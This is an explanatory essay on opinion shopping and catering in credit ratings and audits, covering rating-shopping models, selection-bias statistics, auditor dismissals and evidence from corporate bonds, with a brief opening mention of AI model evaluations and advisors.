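# Opinion shopping in credit ratings and audits, and in the choice of AI advisors

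## Who chooses and pays for credit ratings and audits

Opinion shopping is the practice of looking for an expert who will give the opinion one wants, when one also chooses the expert and often pays for the work. Rietberg (1988), in *Auditor Changes and Opinion Shopping*, traced complaints about it in accounting back to a 1926 speech by George O. May of Price Waterhouse. Economists have since studied the same behaviour among banks that collect several credit ratings and publish the best. It can also arise in artificial intelligence, where a company may hire the firm that tests its models for dangers, and where anyone can ask several AI systems the same question and act on the most agreeable answer.

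Credit ratings and audits are the cases with the longest record. In both, the party being judged chooses and pays the rater or auditor, although the people who rely on the opinion are mostly outsiders, such as investors and lenders.

### What the opinions are, and what gives them force

A credit rating is an agency's judgement of how likely a borrower is to repay its debt in full and on time. Agencies give letter grades, from AAA for the safest debt down through the rest of "investment grade" to "speculative" grades, or junk. S&P, Moody's and Fitch control about 94 percent of the business. The issuer, the company or bank that sells a bond or other security, wants a high grade because investors will then accept a lower interest rate.

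Rules add to that incentive. In 1936 US regulators barred banks from holding bonds rated speculative in recognised rating manuals, and state insurance regulators adopted similar requirements over the following decades. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, began to use ratings in its own rules. It let brokerage firms hold less capital, the firm's own money that absorbs losses, against higher-rated bonds, and it counted only ratings from agencies it recognised. Many pension funds and money market funds could buy only securities above a certain grade, because of regulation or their own bylaws. An issuer whose bond is rated too low therefore loses these buyers, even if they think the bond is a good investment.

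An audit is an outside accountant's examination of a company's financial statements. Managers write the statements. The auditor then gives an opinion on whether they fairly present the company's position under generally accepted accounting principles, the profession's shared standards. Rietberg lists four possible outcomes:

- An unqualified opinion, or clean opinion, has no reservations.
- A qualified opinion accepts the statements except for some named problem or uncertainty.
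- An adverse opinion rejects them as a fair picture.
- A disclaimer records that the auditor could not reach a conclusion, usually for want of information.

An auditor may accept every figure in a company's accounts and still issue a going-concern opinion, which warns of substantial doubt that the company will survive the coming year. Since the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which followed a run of accounting scandals, auditors of public companies have also reported on internal control, the checks a company runs to keep errors out of its accounts. If even one serious flaw, called a "material weakness", remains at year-end, the auditor must give an adverse opinion on those controls.

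The law also creates much of the demand for audits. The SEC requires public companies to file audited statements, and at the time Rietberg wrote, it accepted only unqualified opinions on them. Managers have personal reasons to want an unqualified opinion, since they often own shares or options in the company and a qualified opinion tends to push the share price down. Although creditors, stockholders and the investing public don't hire the auditor, the Supreme Court called the auditor a "public watchdog" who owes them ultimate allegiance, in a 1984 case that SEC Commissioner Aulana Peters quotes in *The Accounting Profession* (1985).

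### Why issuers came to pay for ratings

For about sixty years, rating agencies sold their opinions to the people who used them. John Moody published his first ratings of railroad bonds in 1909, and his company charged investors a subscription. In the early 1970s the agencies switched to the issuer-pays model, in which the seller of a security chooses and pays the agency.

The usual explanation for why issuers began paying for ratings in place of subscribers is the photocopier. A rating is a few letters and some pages of analysis, so once copying became cheap, one subscriber could share it with everyone else. *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) cautiously reports this as what people believe happened. Another explanation is that financial markets had grown more complex. The two are compatible, since complexity made analysis more expensive just as copying made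 it easier for readers to avoid paying. The SEC's 1975 rule came too late to have started the change, though it probably made issuers more willing to pay.

Charging the issuer solved the copying problem, because the issuer wants everyone to see its rating. It also changed the customer from a subscriber, who lost money by relying on an inflated rating, to an issuer, who gains from one.

### One rating, from proposal to publication

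In structured finance, a bank that holds $500 million of home loans, for example, can move them into a pool and sell claims on the borrowers' repayments. The claims come in layers, called tranches. Repayments go to the top tranche first, and the bottom tranche takes the first losses, so the top tranche can earn an AAA rating even when many of the loans are weak. The bank can then pool tranches and sell claims on them in the same way. A collateralized debt obligation (CDO) is a structured security whose pool consists of bonds, loans or tranches from earlier deals.

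The bank drafts the deal, including the tranche sizes, and decides which agency to show it to. This is its first chance to choose an agency, and it may already know whose method gives higher ratings to loans of this sort. The agency replies with a shadow rating, a preliminary grade that only the bank and the agency see.

Once it has a shadow rating, the bank can pay to make it official, drop the agency and try a competitor, or redraw the deal and ask again, for instance by shrinking the AAA layer so that more of the pool absorbs losses before it does. Skreta and Veldkamp quote a 2008 *New York Times Magazine* account according to which the bank paid only if the agency delivered the rating it wanted. Their own model instead has one fee for the shadow rating and a further fee for publication. They also point out that agency and issuer negotiate the rating and the structure together, so the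 product an agency first looked at rarely comes to market. This makes an abandoned shadow rating hard to compare with the one investors see.

Publication closes the episode but not the relationship. The bank will bring another deal before long, and it can take that one elsewhere.

Ratings shopping is a form of opinion shopping in which an issuer sees several shadow ratings and publishes only the favourable ones. Some ratings stay private even after the issuer accepts them. A private letter rating goes only to the issuer and selected investors, so nobody else can check it against the security's later performance.

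### One audit, from appointment to signed report

Who formally appoints the auditor varies by country. In 1985 a US congressman asked how anyone expected independence from auditors "hired, fired and paid by the corporate managers". Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. As the Act instructed, the SEC (2003), in *Standards Relating to Listed Company Audit Committees*, directed stock exchanges to refuse to list any company that failed to meet new requirements. The main requirement concerns the audit committee, a group of board members who must meet specific criteria for independence. According to Mondaq's *SEC Issues Final Rules on Audit Committee Standards*, a legal briefing, this committee must itself appoint, pay, retain and oversee the auditor, and settle disagreements between auditor and management. Shareholders may still vote on the choice. Some European countries let shareholders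 make the decision themselves, and the trade publication PLANSPONSOR reported that the SEC adjusted its rule for foreign companies to allow for this.

These rules take the decision away from the managers whose figures are being examined, but it stays inside the company, which still pays.

An audit starts with the appointment of a firm, often after several have bid. The auditors test samples of transactions and argue with management over how to record the difficult ones. Rietberg gives an example of such an argument. A manufacturer wants to develop a costly new technology without showing the expense in its own accounts, so it sets up a subsidiary, sells the subsidiary's shares to outside investors, and lends it the money. The parent can convert its loans into shares and dominates the subsidiary's board. The auditors conclude that the two are in substance one business and insist on combining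 their accounts. The company describes the deal to a second firm, which is willing to keep the accounts separate. When the first firm says it will issue a qualified opinion, the company dismisses it and hires the second.

A client can shop for an audit opinion at several points. It can choose among bidders at the start, consult an outside firm in the middle of the year, or dismiss its auditor once the coming opinion is clear. After the opinion appears, it can decline to reappoint the firm for the following year. Newton, Persellin and colleagues (2016) observe in *Internal Control Opinion Shopping and Audit Market Competition* that a client can best predict its auditor's conclusion late in the reporting period, which makes a late dismissal more suspicious than an earlier one.

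A bond issuer can keep an unwelcome rating unpublished, but an audit client cannot withhold an unwelcome report, because it must file audited accounts every year and tell the SEC when it changes auditors. It has to act before the auditor signs, by replacing the auditor or persuading it to change its opinion. This may be one reason why research on ratings deals so much with ratings that issuers don't disclose, while research on audits concentrates on auditor dismissals.

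Regulators have tried or considered several ways to limit the client's choice. Mandatory rotation requires a company to change its audit firm, or the partner in charge, after a fixed number of years. In a joint audit, two independent firms sign one report and share responsibility for it. An assigned rater or auditor is one that a regulator, a lottery or another third party picks for the client.

### Shopping and the honest second opinion

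In 1985 the SEC described opinion shopping as changing accountants to find one whose reading of the accounting principles "frustrates the reporting of the true economic substance" of transactions. *Do Managers Successfully Shop for Compliant Auditors?* quotes broader SEC wording, which covers the search for an auditor willing to support an accounting treatment that helps the company meet its reporting objectives, "even though that treatment might frustrate reliable reporting". Under that wording, a company can shop for opinions without dismissing its auditor or disputing the final opinion, since it can seek a single favourable estimate in accounts that receive a clean opinion either way.

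Both definitions depend on the company's purpose, and most changes of auditor have an innocent one. Rietberg cites interviews, reported in congressional hearings, with companies that had recently switched. Of these companies, 32 percent gave lower cost as a reason, 29 percent better service and 19 percent the need for a larger firm. He calls the search for cheaper or more competent work "auditor shopping" and does not object to it. But companies can give a respectable reason for a switch when they had another motive.

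Accountants who defended opinion shopping in the 1980s compared it to a patient getting a second opinion. They argued that accounting is an art in which competent people can reach different answers from the same facts, and that management is entitled to hear those answers. Rietberg accepted that accounting involves judgement but rejected the comparison on two grounds. First, a patient wants to learn what is wrong, while an opinion shopper already knows the answer it wants and needs someone to lend it credibility. Second, a patient suffers the consequences of a bad opinion, whereas an audit opinion mainly serves creditors and investors, who had no part in choosing the auditor. The second objection seems stronger, because patients also sometimes look for a doctor who will tell them what they hope to hear, but they risk their own health when they do.

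A better defence of clients who leave is that experts are sometimes wrong and the client may know it. *Informationally Motivated Auditor Replacement* (Dye, 1991) models a company that weighs how a change of auditor will look to outsiders. If the company and the auditor know the same things, and the financial statements can convey them, the company never replaces the auditor. If the company knows more than the auditor, and the statements reflect only what the auditor knows, replacement becomes more likely the better the company's information is and the worse the auditor's. A sound company whose auditor has found mostly discouraging evidence therefore has good reason to look for another, and investors may end up better informed if it does.

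Dye's sound company and the SEC's opinion shopper both receive an unfavorable opinion and look for a more favorable one. Managers nearly always know more about their business than the auditor does, so they can always claim to have better information. Later events can help distinguish the two cases. Chen, Francis and Hou (2017), in *Opinion Shopping through Same-Firm Audit Office Switches*, studied US companies that avoided going-concern opinions by moving to another office of the same audit firm. These companies tended to be at low risk of bankruptcy, to choose offices that gave few false warnings, and to report higher-quality earnings afterwards. The researchers concluded that these moves mostly reflected better information. Moving between offices is a mild form of switching, however, so the result may not hold for companies that leave the firm altogether.

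Whether a client is opinion shopping depends on whether it chose the expert for accuracy or for the answer. One way to tell is to ask what the client would have done if the new expert had agreed with the old one. A client who wanted the truth would have taken the agreement as evidence. Broadview Financial, a savings and loan holding company, kept looking for a different answer. It had counted a $4 million fee from a land sale as revenue, although the money came from a loan that Broadview itself had made to finance the purchase. When its auditors learned this, they told the company to restate its accounts. Broadview approached four other large accounting firms before it found one that would accept its treatment. In 1985 it settled with the SEC, without admitting or denying guilt, and restated its accounts.

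The new expert's conduct can also be evidence of opinion shopping, because an expert hired for accuracy would want to know why the client and the previous expert disagreed. In a 1984 case, two savings and loan companies had replaced their auditors after a dispute over how to account for certain securities. According to Peters, the new auditors never asked the old ones about the disagreement, although professional standards required them to.

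Newton and colleagues also count it as opinion shopping when a company keeps an auditor who is less likely than a replacement to give an adverse opinion. Records of auditor changes do not show this kind of choice.

Opinion shopping can distort published opinions in two ways. The first is selection, where the client chooses which opinion to publish, so the published one can be too favourable even if every expert is honest. The second is pressure, where experts soften their opinions to win or keep clients who they know can leave. Economists call this catering, and it can happen even if no client ever leaves.

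## How choosing among honest opinions biases the one that is published

The bias that comes from selection is a matter of statistics, and it arises with any expert, however honest, whose opinions contain some error.

### How far too high

Rating agencies split most letter grades into finer steps called notches, such as A+, A and A−. Suppose a bond deserves an A. Each agency tries to give the right grade and misses by a random amount, but its ratings are unbiased, meaning they are right on average. Suppose also that the errors follow a bell-shaped normal distribution with a standard deviation (roughly, the size of a typical miss) of one notch.

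Suppose an issuer asks two agencies for ratings and publishes the higher one. The higher rating equals the average of the two plus half the gap between them. If both ratings are unbiased, their average is also unbiased, so the published rating is too high on average by half the average gap. For independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ, the average gap is 2σ/√π. The published rating is therefore too high by σ/√π on average, or 0.56 of a notch when σ is one notch.

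The excess grows with the number of agencies asked, though by less each time:

| Opinions collected | Average excess of the highest, in notches | Chance of at least one pass, if each expert passes 20% of such cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 20% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 36% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 49% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 67% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 89% |

The last column covers pass-or-fail opinions, such as an auditor's decision to accept or reject an accounting treatment. If each expert independently accepts a case with probability p, all n experts refuse with probability (1 − p)^n, so at least one accepts with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p = 0.2, a client willing to try three experts has about a 49% chance of finding one who accepts.

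Repeated tries also make a pass less informative. Suppose an expert passes 80 percent of sound cases and 20 percent of unsound ones. A pass from one expert is four times as likely for a sound case as for an unsound one. If every client can try up to three experts, 99 percent of sound cases and 49 percent of unsound ones get a pass, so a pass is only about twice as likely for a sound case.

These figures assume independent errors, but real raters often share data and methods. If r is the correlation between two raters' errors (0 when they are unrelated, 1 when they are identical), the bias from publishing the higher rating is σ√((1 − r)/π). With σ at one notch, the bias is 0.40 of a notch when r is 0.5 and 0.18 when r is 0.9, because raters with similar errors give the issuer less to choose from. Raters who agree aren't necessarily more accurate. When r is 1, there is no selection bias, but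 both ratings can still be two notches too high.

Raters disagree even about ordinary companies. In *Does Rating Analyst Subjectivity Affect Corporate Debt Pricing?* (2016), Fracassi, Petry and Tate found that a company's rating depends partly on which analyst handles it. Some analysts were persistently more optimistic than others, and differences between companies, periods or agencies did not explain this.

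### What an issuer does with two ratings

Skreta and Veldkamp modeled this selection effect in a securities market to find out why inflated ratings became a concern only in the 2000s, even though issuers had been paying for ratings since the 1970s.

In the model, an issuer has a fixed quantity of a security to sell, and investors don't know what it will pay. A rating is an unbiased estimate of that payoff with a normally distributed error. The issuer can buy a shadow rating from one of two agencies, look at it, and then decide whether to buy one from the other. It then publishes any or none of the ratings it has bought and pays a fee for each one published. Finally, it auctions the security, and all buyers pay the price at which demand equals the quantity for sale.

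Investors dislike risk, so the price depends on both the payoff they expect and their uncertainty about it:

p = (E − ρVx) / R

Here E is the expected payoff and V is its variance, given the ratings the issuer has published. The quantity for sale is x, ρ measures how much investors dislike risk, and R is the return on a safe investment. Investors calculate E as a weighted average of their prior expectation and the published ratings, giving more weight to the more precise ones. Each published rating also reduces V.

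Publishing the lower of two ratings therefore reduces E, which lowers the price, but also makes investors more certain, which raises it. In Skreta and Veldkamp's numerical example, investors initially expect a payoff of 10 with a variance of 0.5, and the issuer has 2.5 units to sell. Suppose the ratings have a standard deviation of 1 and the higher one is 11. If the issuer publishes only that rating, the price is 9.22 per unit. Adding a lower rating of 10.5 raises the price to 9.47, because the gain in certainty outweighs the slightly worse estimate. Adding a lower rating of 9 instead would cut the price to 9.10. Once the publication fee is counted, the issuer withholds any lower rating below about 10.

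An issuer in this model hides a lower rating only if it is far enough below the best one. The best-of-two figure of 0.56 therefore overstates the bias when the issuer would have published both ratings.

### Complexity and competition

Skreta and Veldkamp define a complex asset as one whose ratings contain more error. When an asset is very simple, the agencies give it almost identical ratings, so an issuer gains nothing by shopping. As the error grows, the ratings differ more, and an issuer disappointed by its first rating has more reason to try the other agency. Past some level of complexity, shopping becomes worthwhile and the published ratings become biased.

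The value of another rating doesn't keep rising with complexity, however, because investors know that ratings of very complex assets are unreliable and give them little weight. Even a flattering rating then barely moves the price. In the numerical example, the issuer buys one shadow rating when complexity is low, two when it is moderate, one when it is higher, and none at the highest levels. The bias grows with complexity over most of this range and disappears when ratings become too noisy to be worth buying.

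In the model, an issuer with two nearly identical ratings publishes only one, because the other would reduce uncertainty too little to repay its fee. The usual summary, that issuers of simple assets publish every rating, is therefore slightly inaccurate. Hiding the second rating does no harm, since it is practically the same as the published one.

The threshold could explain the timing. Ordinary corporate bonds may have been simple enough for decades that agencies rarely differed by much. Then structured finance, which is harder to rate, became a larger part of the market. This explanation does not require issuers to have become less scrupulous or agencies less honest. It describes only how a bias could have arisen, and Skreta and Veldkamp stated that they did not set out to prove that one had.

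Issuers can also choose how complex to make a security. If they had to publish every rating, they would prefer simple securities, because investors pay more when they are more certain. When issuers can hide ratings, they can also gain from complexity, because it spreads the ratings out and raises the highest one. Under some conditions this gain exceeds the loss from investors' uncertainty, and issuers deliberately design assets that are harder to rate.

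Competition among agencies can make the bias worse. With more agencies in the market, an issuer can collect more ratings before it chooses, and price competition may make each shadow rating cheaper. Skreta and Veldkamp prove that the bias then rises, or stays the same if issuers don't ask for more ratings than before. Competition improves quality when buyers leave sellers who make mistakes, but an issuer has no reason to leave an agency that rates it too high.

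### Whether investors correct for it

The model's weakest premise is that investors take every published rating at face value. Most buyers of complex securities are institutions, which can work out that issuers prefer to publish good news. Skreta and Veldkamp reply that investors use past results to learn how far to trust ratings. If those results came mainly from simple assets, ratings would look unbiased, and investors would need a long record of complex assets to discover the bias. That can explain a temporary error but not a permanent one. In a column for CEPR, a network of economists, Skreta and Veldkamp accepted that shopping distorts prices only while buyers are unaware of it, and they thought major investors must have been somewhat aware of it by the time the column was written.

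An investor who knows how many ratings the issuer collected can correct for the bias. If the issuer asked two agencies and published the higher rating, the investor can subtract 0.56 of a notch. The corrected rating has a standard deviation of about 0.83 of a notch, which is better than the 1 notch of a single unselected rating but worse than the 0.71 of the average of both.

Economists have a stronger argument, called unravelling, that hiding should fail altogether. Suppose investors know that an issuer holds a second, unpublished rating, which could be A, BBB or BB. If they priced the security as though the hidden rating were average, issuers with an A would gain by publishing it. Investors would then know that any rating still hidden was BBB or BB, so issuers with a BBB would publish too. Only a BB would stay hidden, and investors would treat silence as a BB, so hiding would gain the issuer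 nothing. Skreta and Veldkamp accept that if investors in their model were fully sophisticated, something like this would happen and issuers would publish every rating.

Unravelling requires investors to know that the hidden rating exists. Sangiorgi and Spatt (2015), in *Opacity, Credit Rating Shopping and Bias*, model what happens when investors cannot see which agencies an issuer has contacted. The agencies in their model are honest and the investors are fully rational.

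In their model, a company wants to carry out a project that costs 1 and sell investors a claim on the project's earnings. In one example, a good project pays 2, a bad one pays nothing, and 40 percent are good. A rating is either high or low and is right 90 percent of the time. Without a rating, the project is worth 0.8, less than it costs. With one high rating it is worth 1.71, and with two it is worth 1.96. One high and one low rating cancel out, leaving it at 0.8.

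If investors believed that every company bought only one rating, a company with a high rating could secretly buy another. If the second was also high, the company could publish both and sell for 1.96. If it was low, the company could hide it and still sell for 1.71. Unless the second rating was expensive, companies would buy it, and the investors' belief would be wrong. If investors believed instead that every company bought two, they would conclude that any company showing a single high rating was hiding a low one.

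Sangiorgi and Spatt show that the market can settle between these two beliefs. Companies with a high rating sometimes buy another, so an investor who sees a single high rating cannot tell whether a low one exists. In the example, these companies buy another rating 68 percent of the time, and about 31 percent of companies showing a single high rating are therefore hiding a low one. Projects with a single high rating fail about 29 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent if no company had hidden anything. Investors respond by paying about 1.43 instead of 1.71, which Sangiorgi and Spatt call a selective disclosure discount.

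Investors pay 1.43 for such claims, which is what the claims are worth on average, but the hidden ratings still cause losses. Companies that bought only one rating sell for less than their projects are worth. Companies with a hidden low rating go ahead with projects that are worth 0.8 and cost 1, which wastes money whoever bears the loss. Both groups' published ratings look the same, so an investor can correct for the average bias but cannot tell which ratings are inflated.

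The model shows that shopping can occur even when investors are rational. It does not prove that shopping must occur, because there are other possible outcomes, including some in which companies buy two ratings and publish both. Sangiorgi and Spatt obtained the same main results with ratings that vary continuously, as Skreta and Veldkamp's do.

Rating agencies have a reason not to reveal who has bought their ratings, because a company will pay more for a second rating if it can hide an unfavourable result. In Sangiorgi and Spatt's model, each agency decides whether to reveal its buyers. Secrecy can last under conditions where openness cannot, because one agency would gain by becoming secretive and charging more.

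### Evidence from corporate bonds

Kronlund (2020), in *Do Bond Issuers Shop for Favorable Credit Ratings?*, looked for shopping in ordinary US corporate bonds. Nobody can observe the ratings that issuers abandoned, so he used published ones. He estimated which agencies tended to rate each company's bonds more generously than their competitors did, then checked which agencies rated that company's new bonds.

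The more generous agencies were more likely to rate the bonds. The pattern was strongest among bonds with only one rating and among complex bonds that are harder to rate, as Skreta and Veldkamp's model predicts. Issuers also often delayed a less favourable rating until after they had sold the bond, so it became public too late to affect the price they received.

Kronlund also tested whether investors correct for the selection. Bonds with upward-biased ratings were more likely to be downgraded and to default, and investors demanded a higher yield, or return, to buy them. Skreta and Veldkamp's assumption that investors don't correct at all therefore looks wrong for corporate bonds. Sangiorgi and Spatt cited an earlier version of this result in support of their own approach. *Ratings Quality and Borrowing Choice* also found higher yields on bonds whose issuer-paid ratings were more favourable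 than their investor-paid ratings. Some companies with favourable issuer-paid ratings replaced public bonds with loans from better-informed lenders, apparently to avoid the higher yields.

Higher yields show that investors correct in the right direction, but the correction may be incomplete. Fracassi and his co-authors found that the persistent differences between analysts affected companies' borrowing costs, particularly where outsiders depend more on ratings for information. Investors may allow for an agency's known generosity but miss that of the individual analyst.

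If investors discount selected ratings, issuers need another reason to want them. One is regulation, because the rules that tie investors' holdings to grades apply regardless of how the issuer obtained the grade. Bongaerts, Cremers and Goetzmann (2012), in *Tiebreaker*, tested this explanation against two others: that extra ratings give investors useful information, and that issuers are shopping.

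One study examined why some US corporate bonds rated by both Moody's and S&P between 2000 and 2008 also had a rating from Fitch. Under the most common rule of the period, the lower grade counted if a bond had two ratings and the middle one if it had three. A third rating could therefore raise a bond's official grade but never lower it. It mattered most when Moody's and S&P fell on opposite sides of the line between investment grade and junk, because Fitch's rating would then decide which side the bond's official grade fell on.

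Bonds in that position were about twice as likely to obtain a Fitch rating as otherwise similar bonds. If Fitch rated the bond investment grade, its yield spread over government bonds was about 0.41 percentage points lower than if Fitch rated it junk. On a new $500 million bond, that difference would come to about $2 million a year in interest. Elsewhere on the rating scale, adding a Fitch rating had no detectable effect on yields.

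The evidence that Fitch's ratings informed investors was weak. Bongaerts and colleagues scored each agency on how well its ratings predicted defaults over the following year, on a scale where random ratings score zero and perfect ones 100 percent. Moody's scored 77.9 percent, S&P 76.5 percent and Fitch 71.8 percent. Fitch's ratings also did not significantly improve a forecast that already used either Moody's or S&P's ratings.

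The shopping explanation did only slightly better. If it were right, issuers would shop more when a company is hard to assess, but bonds of companies with volatile share prices were less likely to get a Fitch rating, and disagreement among stock analysts made no significant difference. Fitch was, however, more generous on average than Moody's and S&P, especially at the investment-grade line. When those two disagreed, a Fitch rating improved the official grade about 65 percent of the time, rising to about 85 percent when their ratings fell on opposite sides of that line. The researchers called this suggestive of shopping at the boundary, although their abstract concludes that the evidence supports only the regulatory explanation.

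The rule leaves little room for selection. If Fitch's rating is lower than both of the others, the middle of the three is the same grade that counted before, so the issuer gains no regulatory benefit by hiding it. With three honest raters making independent, symmetric errors, the middle rating is right on average, while the lower of two is 0.56 of a notch too low. An issuer can therefore gain from a third opinion without any shopping, because it removes the downward bias of the two-rating rule. The rule protects against selection bias only if Moody's and S&P rate almost everything, as they did in this market, and the third agency is not systematically generous.

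These results conflict with Kronlund's less than they seem to. Bongaerts and colleagues included only bonds rated by both Moody's and S&P, which left out the single-rated bonds, where Kronlund found the strongest signs of shopping.

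## How the fear of losing a client changes the opinion itself

A client can benefit from being free to leave an expert even if it never does. Eric Kolchinsky, who managed a team at Moody's that rated CDOs, told the US commission that investigated the 2008 financial crisis that bankers could easily go elsewhere if one agency refused a deal. He recalled refusing only one deal, which was particularly questionable. The banker then brought in another agency and got the two AAA ratings he wanted. Gary Witt, another former Moody's manager, said that bankers were "more than willing to use the threat of dropping an agency" to win an argument. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, 2013) quotes both men.

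An expert who changes an opinion for fear of losing the client is catering. A client who chooses among honest opinions leaves traces, such as an unpublished rating or a dismissed auditor, but when an expert caters, outsiders may see only a long relationship and a favourable opinion.

### When a rating agency gains by inflating

*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro 2010, published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2012) contains the best-known model of catering. In its simplest version, one agency rates an investment that is equally likely to be good or bad. Good investments never default and bad ones sometimes do. From its analysis, the agency learns which kind the investment probably is, and it can report this truthfully or report "good" regardless.

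The agency sets its fee in advance, but the issuer sees the report before deciding whether to pay for it and publish it. A bad report would only lower the price investors will pay, so the issuer never buys one. An honest agency therefore earns nothing when it finds a bad investment.

Some investors are sophisticated and understand the agency's incentives, while others are trusting and take every rating at face value. The trusting investors may manage other people's money and have little of their own pay at stake, or regulation may require them to buy highly rated securities. An investor buys two units if they believe the investment is good, and one if they don't.

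Bolton and colleagues assume that investors can always tell a lie from an honest mistake after a default, which they admit is somewhat extreme. In their model, if the agency knowingly calls a bad investment good and it defaults, investors ignore the agency's ratings from then on, but they don't punish honest mistakes.

The agency inflates the rating when

fee > chance of exposure × value of the future business it would lose

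The chance of exposure is the probability that the investment is bad, given that the analysis suggested it was, multiplied by the probability that a bad investment defaults.

Suppose an agency's analysis is right 90 percent of the time. It charges $500,000 for a rating and expects future business worth $5 million, which it would lose if caught inflating the rating. If 20 percent of bad investments default, the chance of exposure is 0.9 × 0.2, or 18 percent. Inflating would then cost $900,000 on average, more than the fee, so the agency tells the truth. If only 5 percent of bad investments default, the chance of exposure is 4.5 percent and the expected cost is $225,000, so the agency gains by inflating. With this fee, inflating is profitable when the chance of exposure is below 10 percent.

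The same condition limits what an honest agency can charge. If it charged more than $900,000 in the first case, sophisticated investors would realise it had more to gain than to lose by lying and would disregard its rating.

### Booms, trusting investors and competition

An inflated rating is valuable only if some investors believe it. In the model, the issuer sells an investment with an inflated rating only to trusting investors, at a price that sophisticated investors refuse to pay. The more trusting investors there are, the more the issuer earns from the rating and the higher the fee it will pay.

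Rating inflation should be most common in booms. Defaults are rarer, so an agency is less likely to be caught. Investors have less reason to check for themselves, so more of them take ratings on trust. The large volume of new securities also brings in more fees.

The model also predicts more rating inflation for clients who bring larger deals or return often, because the agency has more to lose by disappointing them. Structured finance had many such clients. Bolton and colleagues cite an SEC sample in which 12 arrangers, the banks that put the deals together, accounted for 80 percent of the business in securities backed by subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with weak credit). In CDOs based on such loans, 11 arrangers accounted for 92 percent of the deals.

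Competition has two opposite effects on catering. When two agencies compete, the issuer can buy both ratings, so each agency can charge only what an additional good rating is worth. This makes inflating ratings less profitable. But each agency also has less future business to lose, which gives it less reason not to inflate.

In a two-period version of the model, the effects cancel out, and a monopoly inflates ratings under the same condition as two competitors. Agencies always inflate in the last period because they have no future business to protect. In the first, they inflate unless the weight of future profits relative to present ones exceeds 1 divided by the chance of exposure. To keep an agency honest, future profits must count for about 5.6 times as much as present ones if the chance of exposure is 18 percent, and about 22 times as much if it is 4.5 percent.

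Competition still does harm in this model, mainly by letting issuers choose which ratings to publish. Two honest agencies serve the market less well than one honest agency, because an issuer with one good and one bad report can publish only the good one and sell to trusting investors. But two honest agencies are better than a single agency that inflates its ratings, and inflated ratings are worse than no ratings at all.

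### When reputation fails to protect quality

Rating agencies have long said that they would not risk their reputation for a fee. A Bear Stearns analyst reported in June 2007 that S&P claimed "reputation is more important than revenues". Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009), in *Rating the raters*, examined this defence in a model where an agency's reputation depends on its record.

In one model of rating agencies, reputation keeps an agency honest only if enough of its income comes from sources other than rating complex products. An agency with a large business in ordinary corporate bonds would put that business at risk by inflating the rating of a complex product such as a collateralized debt obligation, while an agency that earns most of its money from complex products has less other business to lose. The model can also produce cycles, in which an agency builds a reputation with accurate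 ratings and then exploits it by selling inflated ones.

A good reputation can make it easier for a rating agency to get away with lax ratings. As a simplified example, suppose 1 percent of a strict agency's top-rated securities default, compared with 5 percent of a lax agency's. If investors are 95 percent sure that an agency is strict, one default reduces their confidence to 79 percent. If they were only 50 percent sure, it falls to 17 percent. The same default does less damage to the respected agency because investors are more likely to put it down to bad luck.

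The value of a reputation also changes over time. Bar-Isaac and Shapiro, in *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle*, list fee income, default rates, expectations about the future and competition for analysts among the causes.

### Why auditors want to keep their clients

*Auditor Size and Audit Quality* (DeAngelo, 1981) defined the quality of an audit as the probability that the auditor both discovers a problem in the client's accounts and reports it. Catering to the client makes reporting less likely, so a highly competent auditor can still do a poor audit.

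In DeAngelo's account, the first audit of a company costs more than later ones because the auditor has to learn the business. Changing auditors also takes the client time and money. The current auditor can therefore charge somewhat more than its yearly costs without a competitor undercutting it. Firms compete for this future profit, sometimes by bidding below cost for the first year. An auditor loses the remaining profit if the client leaves, which gives it a reason to be lenient.

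An auditor's other clients give it a reason to be strict. If outsiders learn that it approved bad accounts, those clients may leave or insist on lower fees. Suppose each client is worth $500,000 in future profit, leniency has a 10 percent chance of exposure, and exposure would drive away half the firm's other clients. A firm with 10 other clients risks an expected loss of $250,000 to keep $500,000, so it gains by being lenient. A firm with 100 other clients risks an expected loss of $2.5 million, so it does better to report the problem. DeAngelo concluded that larger audit firms have less incentive to cater to a client, even if their auditors are no more skilled.

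This argument treats a firm as a single decision-maker. A partner whose pay and career depend on one large client may cater to that client even when doing so would hurt the firm as a whole. Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest audit firms, collapsed in 2002 after the scandal over its client Enron, even though it had an enormous client base to protect.

The client's threat to leave also has to be believable. Teoh (1992), in *Auditor Independence, Dismissal Threats, and the Market Reaction to Auditor Switches*, analysed how that threat interacts with what investors conclude when a company changes auditors. If a qualified opinion would reduce the share price by 5 percent and a switch by 2 percent, the company gains by leaving. If investors are so suspicious that a switch would reduce the price by 7 percent, the company does better to stay, and the auditor can ignore the threat.

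How investors should interpret a change of auditor depends partly on the previous opinion. After a clean opinion, a change may suggest that the old auditor was about to object to something. After a qualified opinion, investors already know about the problem, and a change may mean that the company expects a better opinion elsewhere. Most companies change auditors for innocent reasons, so investors who always assumed the worst would usually be wrong. Their reluctance to assume the worst makes leaving less damaging for a company and its threat to leave more credible.

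### Fitch's growth as a test

*How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) tested the effect of competition on ratings of US corporate bonds. Moody's and S&P had dominated this market for decades, but Fitch then grew through mergers and new business. Its share of ratings in the median industry rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. The share grew much faster in some industries than in others. In real estate, the average rose from 17 percent in 1995–2000 to 42 percent in 2001–2006, while in one group of transport industries it rose only from 12 to 15 percent.

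Becker and Milbourn used these differences to see how Moody's and S&P responded to competition from Fitch. Both agencies rate essentially every taxable corporate bond sold publicly in the United States, whether or not the issuer pays, so issuers cannot hide their ratings. If the two agencies' grades rise when Fitch becomes a stronger competitor, issuers' choice of which ratings to publish cannot be the reason.

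Their company ratings rose by an average of 0.19 of a notch when Fitch's share rose by 14 percentage points, or one standard deviation. That is equivalent to about one company in five moving up a notch. The increase was larger for companies with more debt, which have more to gain from a high rating. This fits the idea that agencies were responding to their clients.

The ratings also became less informative. Becker and Milbourn found that the relationship between ratings and bond yields was about a third weaker in industries where Fitch's share was high than in those where it was low. In one of their tests, companies that S&P rated as speculative were 7.7 times as likely as investment-grade companies to default within three years when Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was high.

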